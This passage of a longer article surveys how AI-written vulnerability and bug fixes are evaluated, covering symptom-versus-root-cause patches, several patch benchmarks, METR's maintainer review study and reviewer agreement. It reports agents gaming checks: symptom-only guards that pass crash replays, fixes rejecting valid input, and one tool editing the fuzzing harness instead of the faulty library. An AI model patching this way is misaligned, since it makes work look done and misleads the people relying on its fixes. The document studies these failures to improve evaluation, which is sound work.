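int days[12] = {31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31};

int position(int month) {
    return month;
}

int days_in(int month) {
    int i = position(month);
    return days[i];
}
```

C numbers the entries of an array from 0, so December is entry 11 and `position` should return `month - 1`. As written, a file dated December makes `days_in` read entry 12, which doesn't exist, and the sanitizer stops the program.

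A model might leave `position` alone and add a line to `days_in`, just before the crash:

```c
if (i > 11) return 0;
```

The December file no longer crashes the program, but December now has no days and the other months are still wrong (February gets March's 31). Any other function that calls `position` may still read past the end of an array. Another bad fix would stop the crash by rejecting every valid December date when the program reads the file. Both bad fixes would pass the crash replay, as would the right fix.

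Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, call a patch a root-cause fix if it repairs the underlying defect and a symptom fix if it only prevents or reduces the crash. The sanitizer's report can lead a model to fix the symptom, because its stack trace lists only the functions still running when the program crashes. In the example, the mistake is in `position`, which returns before the crash, so the trace lists `days_in` and its callers but not `position`.

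*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined patches by OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, for 300 bugs in C and C++ projects. The agent passed the crash replay on 97.3% of the bugs, and 81% of its patches edited a function in the stack trace. Human fixes are often there too, so the 81% figure alone proves little. But on the 92 tasks where the human fix lay outside the trace, 64% of the agent's patches still edited a function inside it.

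One of these bugs was in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler turns a program into instructions, which a virtual machine runs. For certain assignments, the compiler passed the arguments in a form that the virtual machine didn't expect. The human fix corrects the compiler. The agent's fix adds a check to one of the virtual machine's routines for reading arguments, so the other routines remain exposed. Some inputs still produce wrong answers without crashing.

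A fix can also reject valid input. PHP's `range()` makes a list of numbers between two limits. It accepts a mixture of numbers and text, as in `range(9.9, '0')`, but it crashed on a different mixture of types. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares the human fix with a more defensive one that raises an error unless both limits are text at the point of the crash. Both fixes stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one rejects `range(9.9, '0')` and so fails the test that the developers added with their fix. Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs that come with such a test, and found that models had low success rates on these tests and that newer models did only slightly better.

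### How AutoPatchBench compares program states

In April 2025, Meta released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 C and C++ bugs that tests fixes in two stages besides replaying the crash. Each bug comes with a human fix, and Meta included the bug only if that fix itself passed a fuzzing test.

The first added stage fuzzes the patched program with the harness that found the original crash. A harness is the small program that feeds inputs to the code under test. This stage can catch a fix that blocks one crashing input but lets similar ones through. It would not catch the fix that rejects December, because fuzzing detects crashes and rejecting valid data doesn't cause one.

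The second stage is a form of differential testing that compares the model fix with the human fix inside a debugger, a tool that can pause a running program and read its variables. The two fixes may change different functions, so a script first has to find a suitable place to compare them:

1. It finds the chains of calls that lead to the functions each fix changed.
2. It finds the lowest function that the chains for the two fixes share.
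3. It goes one level up, to the caller of that function, and records the arguments, return values and local variables there.
4. It does this for a varied set of inputs from fuzzing and looks for differences between the two fixes.

Suppose a function named `print_calendar` calls `days_in` in the example above. The human fix changed `position` and the model fix changed `days_in`, so the lowest function on both chains is `days_in`, and the script compares the variables of its caller, `print_calendar`. For the December file, `print_calendar` has received 31 under the human fix and 0 under the model fix. Comparing the caller's variables avoids counting harmless differences inside the patched functions, such as an extra variable.

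Some values change from run to run whichever fix is in place, so the script runs each input three times and ignores anything that varies. It also ignores any field whose name contains "build" or "time", because a build identifier stays the same between runs of one patched version but differs between two versions. These rules are crude, since three runs can miss a value that rarely changes, and the name rule would skip a field called `timeout` even if a fix set it incorrectly.

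If the analysis times out under both fixes, AutoPatchBench counts their behaviour as the same. This avoids rejecting a correct fix because the program is slow to analyse, but it also accepts wrong fixes without any evidence that they behave the same. For some bugs, the crashing input never reached the point of comparison under the human fix, so the script had nothing to compare.

Meta's case study tested models that are now old on 113 of the simpler bugs, each with its cause in a single function. The models produced patches that passed the build and crash replay for about 60% of the bugs, but patches that also passed the two further stages for only 5% to 11%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate fell from 61.1% (69 bugs) to 5.3% (6 bugs).

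The repair tool contributed to these results. It showed the model only the functions in the stack trace and told it to assume that the cause was in one of them. It also had the model retry after a failure, and Meta found that patches that merely hid the crash were more common after retries in the same conversation.

### How far the comparison agreed with experts

Security experts also helped Meta compare 44 of Llama 4 Maverick's patches with the human fixes. All 44 had passed ten minutes of fuzzing.

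| | Debugger comparison accepted | Debugger comparison rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans judged correct | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Humans judged wrong | 7 | 32 | 39 |
| Total | 12 | 32 | 44 |

Three measures summarise the table:

- Precision is the share of accepted patches that were correct: 5 / 12 = 41.7%.
- Recall is the share of correct patches that the comparison accepted: 5 / 5 = 100%.
- Accuracy is the share of all patches on which the comparison and the humans agreed: (5 + 32) / 44 = 84.1%.

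As with Invalidator, the accuracy figure is misleading, because rejecting all 44 patches would have scored 88.6%. A better argument for the comparison is that it rejected 32 of the 39 wrong patches that had passed fuzzing, which saves reviewers a lot of work. Its perfect recall was measured on only five correct patches. A check that wrongly rejected a third of correct fixes would still accept all five about 13% of the time.

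The low precision means that even the scores after full checking were too high. The 12 accepted patches cover 10.6% of the 113 bugs, but the five that the humans also accepted cover only 4.4%.

### Stronger agents and longer checks

PatchBench, from September 2026, is the newest comparable test. Its 213 tasks are deliberately hard, since the human fix always lies outside the stack trace. Shen and colleagues moved old bugs into newer versions of the projects and altered the code around them, so that a model couldn't pass by reproducing a fix from its training data. They checked the human fixes by hand, dropped the tasks where the fix didn't remove the bug's cause, and removed unrelated edits from the rest.

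A patch has to prevent crashes on the original crashing input and on further inputs that the fuzzer finds. It must also pass the project's working unit tests and leave the program in the same output state as the reference fix on harmless inputs. The top three of 11 agents passed more than 97% of tasks when tested on the original crashing input, 75% to 82% with the extra crashing inputs, and roughly half when their patches also had to preserve the program's behaviour. Averaged across all agents, testing only on the original crashing input overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.83.

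In Meta's study, fewer than one in five of the patches that passed the crash replay also passed all the other checks, compared with about half for these agents. The improvement is probably real, especially as PatchBench's bugs are harder, but the two benchmarks use different checks. AutoPatchBench compares internal variables, which can differ between two correct fixes even when the program's output is the same.

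A patch can pass hours of fuzzing without fixing the cause of the bug. Wang, Basque and colleagues gave two agents, Codex and their own Kumushi, the same 178 bugs and the same model, GPT-5.2, and fuzzed each patch for up to 12 hours. Codex produced 153 patches that passed every automatic check, and Kumushi produced 152. Human reviewers judged 248 of these 305 patches to be root-cause fixes and 57 (19%) to be symptom fixes, including 20 that only added a guard at the crash site. Codex produced 34 of the symptom fixes and Kumushi 23, a difference that the automatic checks did not reveal.

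A malformed file header made the audio library libsndfile write past the end of a buffer. Codex determined that the program should check the header, but its final patch left out the most important part of that check and guarded each write instead. Kumushi traced many variants of the crash and analysed which code affected the values involved, then directed the model to the function that reads the header. Its patch rejected the malformed header before decoding began.

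### When a narrower fix is good enough

A guard at the crash site can be useful while the developers work on a full repair. Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMechanic*, built a tool that writes nothing else. The model has to identify the address that the program is about to use, *p*, and the start and end of the memory it may use there. The tool then inserts a check that ends the program if

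*p* < *start* or *p* + *s* > *end*

where *s* is the number of bytes the program is about to read or write.

If the guard is correct, an attack that might have taken over the program can only shut it down. That is usually a good trade for a few days or weeks, though perhaps not for a service that must stay running. The guard's effects are also easier to predict than those of an unrestricted fix. In one case, an earlier tool called PatchAgent stopped a crash by editing the fuzzing harness instead of the faulty video library.

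Zheng and colleagues tested all three tools in the table on 101 bugs, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and then compared every patch that passed the crash replay with the human fix:

| Tool | Passed crash replay | Acceptable | Equivalent to the human fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 34 | 17 |
| PatchAgent | 36 | 23 | 5 |
| San2Patch | 45 | 17 | 4 |

CodeMechanic's 17 equivalent patches include 11 with harmless extra checks. The "acceptable" column also includes narrower patches that block the reported memory error but not other problems the developers fixed at the same time. By this standard, CodeMechanic's and PatchAgent's patches were about equally good (67% and 64% acceptable), and CodeMechanic's advantage came from producing more patches.

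The audit was fairly lenient. The auditors accepted four PatchAgent patches and six San2Patch patches that prevent the memory error but may silently mishandle malformed input. They also counted guards that end the program as equivalent to the human fixes. Either those human fixes also end the program, or they report an error and carry on, and the auditors disregarded the difference.

CodeMechanic's other 17 patches were wrong, mainly for two reasons. Some guards set limits so tight that they stop the program on valid data. These guards still block the attack, but users may not tolerate them for long. Other guards contain a memory address or size copied from the one run the tool observed. They can fail on the next run and leave the vulnerability open, so they aren't acceptable even as a stopgap.

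The defensive fix for PHP's `range()` is harder to justify because it rejects input that PHP is supposed to accept, and it isn't a temporary measure.

### Using the vulnerable program as the reference

Outside a benchmark, there is usually no human fix to compare with. Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DEEPDIFF*, use the original vulnerable program instead. If *V* is that program and *V′* is the patched one, their rule is

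*O*(*V*(*x*)) = *O*(*V′*(*x*)) for every *x* on which *V* does not crash

The form is the same as in FEAgent's definition of equivalence, except that *O* is the set of values the affected function writes to its variables. A fix should change only what happens on the crashing input.

Comparing how the fixed and vulnerable programs handle valid data reveals fixes that wrongly reject it. In opensc, a smart card project, the human fix adds a missing upper limit to a check on file types. An altered version of the fix also reverses the first half of the check, so the program refuses every valid name. The altered version builds, passes the project's tests and no longer crashes, but the comparison reveals the error with any valid name, because the vulnerable program accepts the name and the altered version refuses it.

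To test DeepDiff, Sarker and Lahiri made mutants of the human fixes for 118 bugs, for example by reversing a condition or shifting a limit by one. They kept the 251 mutants that still stopped the crash, along with 134 sound fixes. Running the patched programs on harmless inputs and checking for new crashes or build failures caught 6% of the mutants. Comparing behaviour on the same inputs caught 64% but also flagged 18% of the sound fixes.

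Those false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where most patches may be correct. In a batch of 100 patches, 10 of them wrong, the same rates would give about 6 true alarms and 16 false ones.

Random changes to the crashing input exposed only 10% of the mutants, compared with 64% for inputs that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote after predicting where the programs would differ. Counting the predictions without running any inputs caught 79%, with 19% false alarms. However, when Sarker and Lahiri ran 2,898 of the predicted inputs, only 65% produced a difference.

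Many of the false alarms came from deliberate changes by developers. For example, one opensc fix also makes the program stop on an error it used to ignore. Only 29% of the false alarms came from limitations of the comparison.

The rule can also misjudge fixes for bugs that cause wrong answers as well as crashes. In the calendar example, the correct fix changes the result for almost every month, so DeepDiff would flag it. The guard that gives December no days would pass, because it changes only the result for the input that used to crash. The same problem arises with the mruby bug, because the vulnerable version gave wrong answers on some inputs that didn't crash it.

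### Attacking the patched program

Attacking a fix is a more direct way to test whether it removes a vulnerability. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one agent demonstrate a known vulnerability and another write a patch that blocked the demonstration. The first agent then looked for ways around the patch, and the second had to block each one it found. The study covered 101 vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects, many of which don't involve a crash.

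In 41 of the 101 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the first demonstration. Across four models, the rate ranged from 31% to 47%. The system ran each bypass to confirm that it worked, but didn't check whether it was a new route or the same one in another form. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore treat 41% as an upper limit on the share of runs with a distinct bypass.

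They also wrote attacks by hand to score the final patches and never showed them to the agents. One group of 324 attacks worked on the vulnerable program but failed against the official human fix. Patches written in a single attempt, without an attacking agent, blocked an average of 78.1% of these attacks per bug, and the full process raised this to 84.7%. A typical patch therefore stopped most of the attacks that the human fix stopped, though many patches had some gap.

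The second group of attacks worked on both the vulnerable program and the official fix. Iranmanesh and colleagues found such gaps in 40 of the 101 human fixes. Projects later closed 14 of the gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automatic vulnerability repair, cites an earlier study in which about 12% of human security patches were defective: 7% didn't fully fix the vulnerability, and 5% introduced a new one.

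On the 40 bugs where the human fix let some attacks through, single-attempt model patches blocked an average of 42.1% of those attacks, and the full process blocked 62.5%. Using the human fix as the standard could give a model fix a lower score for being safer.

Tests derived from human fixes can also reject other fixes that work. In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested models on 230 vulnerabilities in Python, JavaScript and Go, and the best model repaired 23.0%. The benchmark's project page, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2025), later announced that some of the security tests had been too closely tied to particular fixes and had rejected others that worked. On the revised tests, released in July 2026, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 83.9%. Better models probably account for much of the rise, but it is unclear from the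 two scores how much came from the fairer tests.

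## Expert review of human and model fixes

A maintainer usually reads a fix before the project merges it. The maintainer may notice a case the tests don't cover, such as a second function with the same bug. They may also object to code that works today but will cause trouble later, a problem that tests of the program's behaviour can't detect.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give an example from a C++ project. The task was to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING()`, which prints warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it for every warning in the program. The maintainer wanted a warning of several lines to go through the helper as a whole. Claude Opus 4.8 instead wrote code of this kind:

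```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. But if someone later changes the helper to write warnings to a file, the second line will still go to the error stream.

Expert judgements of fixes vary between reviewers. If maintainers reject 60% of model fixes, the fixes may be poor, or the maintainers may reject most of the fixes they see. To measure how strict the reviewers are, researchers can mix in human fixes that the project has already merged, without saying which fixes are which. Hiding the source also stops reviewers from being harder on code because they know a model wrote it.

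### A small trial without human fixes

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, first tried expert review without such a baseline. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged without changes.

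Four of those 15 patches had passed all the tests. None of the four came with adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. Only one had a fault in its core functionality. The researchers estimated that the passing patches needed 26 minutes of further work on average, while the original tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours.

One patch in the study contains a mistake that is easier to find by reading the code than by testing it. The task was to write a function that cuts a string without splitting emoji made of several characters. The model's code counts the breaks between visible characters, adds one, and then checks whether the total is zero, which it can never be. The function still returns the right answer for an empty string, so testing its output would not reveal the useless check.

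The reviewers knew that a model had written every patch, and they didn't maintain the projects. They saw no human patches, so there is no way to tell how many of those they would also have rejected.

### The maintainer study of March 2026

METR addressed these problems in a larger study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. Together, they covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

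They reviewed 296 model fixes and 47 human ones. The model fixes came from five models, which the research group Epoch AI had already run on the benchmark. METR's counts imply that 265 of the model fixes had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The human fixes were a random half of the originals.

METR removed leftover debugging files and uploaded each fix to a private copy of the project as it stood when the bug was open. The maintainers then reviewed the fixes on GitHub, as they normally would. They knew that people had written some of the fixes, but not which ones. For each fix, they recorded:

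- whether they would accept it or request changes
- their main reason for requesting changes
- how close the fix was to being mergeable, from 0% to 100%
- how long the review took, and how long they would have needed to write a proper fix themselves
- how confident they were

A maintainer might see several fixes for the same bug, which could have made the later reviews harsher. METR spread these fixes over separate rounds and found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient.

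The reviews differed from ordinary ones in two ways. A project normally runs its tests and style checks on every proposed change, but METR couldn't keep these running for old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them not to object to missing tests, because nobody had properly prompted the models to write any. This second request probably helped the model fixes, given how badly Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done at writing tests in the earlier trial.

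### Why a third of merged human fixes failed

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although their projects had merged all of them. On average, they rated the human fixes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they gave about 85% of them a rating of 80% or higher. They must therefore have considered at least half of the human fixes they rejected nearly ready to merge.

METR used the 68% to adjust the models' results:

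adjusted score = share of model fixes accepted / share of human fixes accepted

If maintainers accept a model's fixes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34% / 68% = 50%. The benchmark's own scores need no adjustment, because every human fix passes the tests.

The division makes sense if maintainers turn down good fixes at the same rate whoever wrote them. Suppose a model writes a good fix for half the tasks, and maintainers reject 32% of good fixes because of personal taste. They then accept fixes for 34% of the tasks, and dividing 34% by 68% recovers the true figure of 50%.

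That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes, which were already in the projects' code. That would raise the 68% and make the models look worse by comparison. But some human fixes may have real faults. The 68% would then reflect the quality of the human fixes as well as the reviewers' strictness, and a score of 50% would mean that a model's fixes were accepted half as often as the human fixes rather than that half of them were acceptable.

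The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on 47 fixes. A 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

### How far merge decisions fell below test scores

Averaged over the five models, the benchmark's scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge rates (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. If *a* is the average share of tasks that pass the tests and *m* is the average share that maintainers accept, then

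*a* − *m* = 34.9
*a* − *m* / 0.68 = 24.2

Solving these gives *a* ≈ 58 and *m* ≈ 23. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the fixes that had passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. According to METR's summary, the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing fixes. LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, reported that the maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches the rates before adjustment.

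Minor objections don't seem to explain the gap. METR also tried counting every passing fix as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the large gap on pytest could be due to a strict reviewer as easily as to worse fixes.

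The study can't establish whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose faster than adjusted merge rates by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that wasn't the best available when it was released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

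METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person:

| Model | Passing fixes reviewed | Task length, judged by tests | Task length, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
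| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length. METR's only firm conclusion from them is that grading by tests produces much longer times than grading by maintainers.

### Rejections for style and for broken behaviour

A rejection is evidence of a hidden error only if the maintainer thought the code did the wrong thing. METR had separate categories for fixes that failed to solve the reported problem, fixes that broke other code, and fixes with poor code quality, which included wordy code and departures from the project's conventions. A fix rejected only for quality may work correctly, so the share of passing fixes in which maintainers found errors by reading must be lower than the share they rejected.

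The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more fixes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without, in the maintainer's view, solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had few additional acceptances. Its main improvement was that maintainers objected only to quality on many tasks where the earlier model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, which helps explain why it does better than Opus 4 in the table when judged by tests but worse when judged by maintainers.

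Even when the maintainers rejected a fix for broken behaviour, they were giving an opinion, since nobody ran a test to confirm each fault. They may also have missed errors that a test would expose. Wang and colleagues instead started with tests on which two fixes behaved differently, then judged which differences were errors.

METR treated every fix that failed the benchmark's tests as one that maintainers would reject. It checked this assumption on the 31 failing fixes, which covered 27 tasks, and found a valid fix for only one task. The result is reassuring, but METR didn't pick the 31 fixes at random, and even with a random sample of 27 tasks, the result would be consistent with a rate as high as 19%.

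### What the study leaves out

The models had one attempt at each bug and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. The comparison was therefore between the models' first drafts and people's finished work. For this reason, METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable fixes, and it expects that better prompting could resolve many of the quality complaints.

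All the bugs were old, so a maintainer's standards may have changed since the original fix was merged, and they may change again as agents write and review more code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and later models may do better.

### Grading newer models against maintainers' criteria

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, has tested newer models by a related standard. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The maintainers write down in advance what they would require of a fix, instead of reading each model's fix, and spend more than 40 hours on each task.

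Some criteria are "blockers", which a fix must meet before the maintainer would merge it, and the rest cover readability and similar qualities. A fix that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, blockers included.

Tests and other automatic checks cover most of what a program can decide, and a language model judges code quality using the maintainer's written instructions. One check runs the model's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail. Mutagent uses a language model to adapt the benchmark's tests to fixes that differ in details such as function names. This reduces false rejections, but it could hide a real fault if the tool changes the tests too much.

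The maintainers also test their criteria by writing a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and checking whether it passes, much as SWE-ABS does with mutants. They then write a valid solution that differs from the reference and check whether the criteria reject it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Some of the criteria test thoroughness. For instance, if the issue describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the model should fix both. These criteria are the most relevant to hidden errors because they catch fixes that appear to do what the issue asks but leave part of the bug in place.

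| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

A fix can pass every blocker and still lose points for quality, so Claude Opus 5.5 must have passed all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts. The other attempts include fixes that failed ordinary tests and fixes with the wrong scope or design. The scores therefore don't show what share of the fixes that pass tests contain errors, and comparing them with METR's merge rates wouldn't measure progress.

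FrontierCode also lacks METR's baseline of unlabelled human fixes, and such fixes might not score well. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the fix that the project merged. Cognition's reviewers often found unusual cases that the merged fix handled badly, and in one project an automated audit found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Some of the reference solutions may differ for other reasons. But if many merged fixes would fail the blockers, a score of 45.5% may be closer to what ordinary human fixes would score than it seems.

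### How often reviewers agree

Only one person reviewed each fix in METR's study, so it can't show how often two maintainers would have agreed. An older experiment gives some idea. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from eight repair tools that predate language models. Five developers judged each patch. They saw it beside the human fix, which was labelled as correct, and said whether the two were equivalent in meaning or answered "I don't know".

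| | Judged wrong | Judged correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 95 | 23 | 118 |
| All agreed, ignoring "I don't know" | 132 | 23 | 155 |
| A majority agreed | 152 | 35 | 187 |

Raw agreement can be misleading here because about four in five of the patches were wrong. Two people who answered at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

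κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is how often two reviewers agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The average across pairs of developers was 0.691, which a widely used scale calls "substantial".

The developers disagreed more about patches the majority thought correct than about those it thought wrong. Of the 35 patches the majority thought correct, 12 (34%) were called wrong by at least one of the five developers. About 13% of the patches the majority thought wrong had a reviewer who called them correct. This may be because one bad input proves a patch wrong, while a reviewer who calls it correct has to be satisfied about every input.

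The developers each had about an hour to review 27 patches, or roughly two minutes per patch, and most were probably new to the code. Maintainers with more time might agree more often. But METR's maintainers had to judge the broader question of whether code was good enough to merge, and people are likely to disagree more about that than about whether two patches do the same thing.

### Verdicts that changed on a second reading

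Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, applied a similar method to early model fixes. They took 251 fixes that SWE-agent, a coding agent running GPT-4, had written for the full SWE-bench, all of which had passed the tests. Three of the researchers independently compared each one with the human fix, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. Aleithan's thesis of March 2025 covers the same 251 fixes but sorts them differently:

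| Verdict | October 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue or comments gave away the solution, or hinted at it | 82 | 84 |
| Incorrect | 32 | 19 |
| Incomplete | 37 | 33 |
| Changed different files or functions | 9 | 10 |
| No problem found | 91 | 105 |

Counting only the last row as successes lowers the agent's score on SWE-bench from 12.47% to 3.97% in the first version and 4.58% in the second. (The first version also gives 5.49% in one place, but 3.97% matches its counts.) These corrected scores underestimate how many bugs the agent fixed, because a fix copied from a comment can be correct. The thesis reports that another agent, AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o, still solved 39 of 64 such issues after the hints were removed.

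A fix in a different file from the developer's isn't necessarily wrong either. Excluding both groups leaves 69 fixes that reviewers judged incorrect or incomplete in 2024 (27%) and 52 in 2025 (21%). The patches hadn't changed, so the drop must come from how reviewers classified them. Wu and colleagues recommend that studies publish their decision rules, disagreements and uncertain cases, which would make such changes easier to understand.

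At least one of the remaining verdicts looks mistaken. Django's `OrderedSet` stores its members, in order, as the keys of a dictionary. A ticket asked for a way to go through the members backwards. According to both versions of the study, the human fix reverses the dictionary, while the model fix reverses only its keys and so produces entirely different output. In Python, however, `reversed(d)` and `reversed(d.keys())` both go through the keys of a dictionary `d` in reverse order. If the study describes the two fixes accurately, they give the same result, and running both on a set of three items would have shown this.

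## Deciding whether a difference from the human fix is an error

When two fixes give different results on the same input, someone has to decide whether the model fix is wrong. This step is adjudication, and it can end in three ways: the model fix is an error, it is an acceptable alternative, or the evidence doesn't settle the matter. A reviewer can work through four questions in order:

1. Is the input valid? If nobody should ever pass this input to the program, neither result is an error.
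2. Does the issue, or the way the program already behaved, settle the right result? If so, the reviewer can judge the model fix against that directly.
3. Did the human fix change something incidental? Developers choose names, wording and limits as they repair a bug, and they often tidy nearby code. A model fix that differs only in such choices is an acceptable alternative.
4. Is the human fix itself wrong? If it is, the difference may count in the model fix's favour.

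The order matters because the reviewer can answer the first two questions without the human fix. In scikit-learn-14496, for example, the bug was in OPTICS, a tool for finding clusters in data. Its `min_samples` setting can be a fraction between 0 and 1, but some fractions caused an error. LearnByInteract's fix missed part of the faulty code, so certain fractions still cause an error, though of a different type. The issue is about exactly these inputs, so the fix is wrong whatever the human fix does.

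The human fix becomes the main evidence only when the issue and the earlier behaviour don't show whether a difference is an error. Even then, the developer may have deliberately chosen something that the project wouldn't insist on.

### The integer password in django-10973

It is debatable whether 12345 without quotation marks is a valid password setting. Yu and colleagues count the 25 model fixes as errors because `subprocess.run` needs text, but that doesn't establish where the conversion should happen. Django could convert the number, or the site's owner could be responsible for adding the quotation marks. It would help to know how the rest of Django handles the setting. If a site with a numeric password otherwise connects to its database normally, its owner can fairly expect `dbshell` to work too.

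Even if the input is valid, neither the issue nor the earlier behaviour requires the model fix to handle it, since the old code crashed on numbers too. Yu and colleagues write that the change required converting passwords to text, but the only changes requested in their summary of the issue are using `subprocess.run` and `PGPASSWORD`. The `str()` in the human fix may be incidental, but it is harmless, so there is no reason to think the human fix is wrong.

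It is still debatable whether a number is a valid password setting, and whether a cleanup that leaves an old crash in place is a faulty fix. A reviewer might reasonably ask for `str()` anyway, since adding it has no downside, but that makes the human fix better without making the model fix an error. "Undecided" seems the fairest verdict on the 25 model fixes unless a Django maintainer settles the matter.

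### Why two thirds of the verdicts were "uncertain"

Wang and colleagues assessed 77 of the 260 fixes that PatchDiff had found to behave differently from the human fix. One researcher studied the issue, both fixes, and the results of the developers' tests and the generated tests, then discussed ambiguous cases with a second researcher. They classified 22 of the fixes as incorrect (28.6%), 4 as correct (5.2%) and 51 as uncertain (66.2%).

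Two of the four correct fixes differed from the human fix only on invalid inputs. The other two differed because part of the human fix was unrelated to the issue.

Most of the uncertain cases involved a detail that the issue didn't specify. In matplotlib-25311, for example, Python couldn't save certain charts to a file because each chart held a reference to its canvas, the object that draws it on the screen. CodeStory's fix drops the canvas when saving, so the loaded chart doesn't have one. The human fix looks the canvas up whenever the program needs it, so it is still available after loading. Both fixes meet the issue's only requirement, that the chart can be saved. The earlier behaviour doesn't provide a comparison, because these charts couldn't be saved and so were never loaded. A user may need the canvas to interact with a loaded chart but may not need it just to read the chart's data.

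A matplotlib maintainer could probably have answered this quickly. Wang and colleagues relied on the benchmark and the projects' code, so some of the 51 cases are uncertain only because nobody asked the maintainers. Others may have no answer yet, because maintainers can go for years without deciding how an unusual case should work.

Of the 26 fixes with a definite verdict, 22 were wrong. The proportion of wrong fixes may be lower among the 51 uncertain ones, because a fix is easier to prove wrong than right, so wrong fixes are more likely to get a definite verdict.

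Wu and colleagues suggest that future datasets include several accepted fixes for each issue and a description of which inputs are valid. That would settle many disputes in advance, though maintainers would have to do much of the work.

### Alarms on patches that researchers had called correct

In the older Java study by Ye and colleagues, RGT's generated tests raised 16 alarms on the 257 patches labelled correct. Ten of the alarms exposed wrong labels, and the researchers who had made those labels agreed in all ten cases. Five researchers said they had missed the generated inputs or given them too little thought.

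The other six alarms were false:

| Reason | Patches |
|---|---|
| The test used an invalid input | 1 |
| The patch raised the same error as the human fix, but from a different function | 2 |
| The human fix included an optimisation as well as the repair | 1 |
| The human fix handled an illegal input imperfectly | 2 |

The invalid input was a negative accuracy. The program searches for the point where a mathematical function equals zero, and it stops when the function's absolute value is no greater than a chosen accuracy. The generated test set that accuracy to about −1,397, so the stopping condition could never be met. A person would guess from the setting's name that it has to be positive, but the test generator had no rule requiring that.

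The optimisation concerned the logarithm of a factorial. For numbers below 20, the human fix looks up the answer in a table, while the patch calculates it. For 10, the table gives 15.104412573075516 and the calculation gives 15.104412573075518. A test that allowed for rounding would have accepted both.

In one of the cases with an imperfect human fix, the input is NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for the result of undefined arithmetic such as 0/0. The human fix silently ignores the problem, while the patch reports an error. Ye and colleagues suggest that the patch is better, so counting the difference as an error would penalise an improvement.

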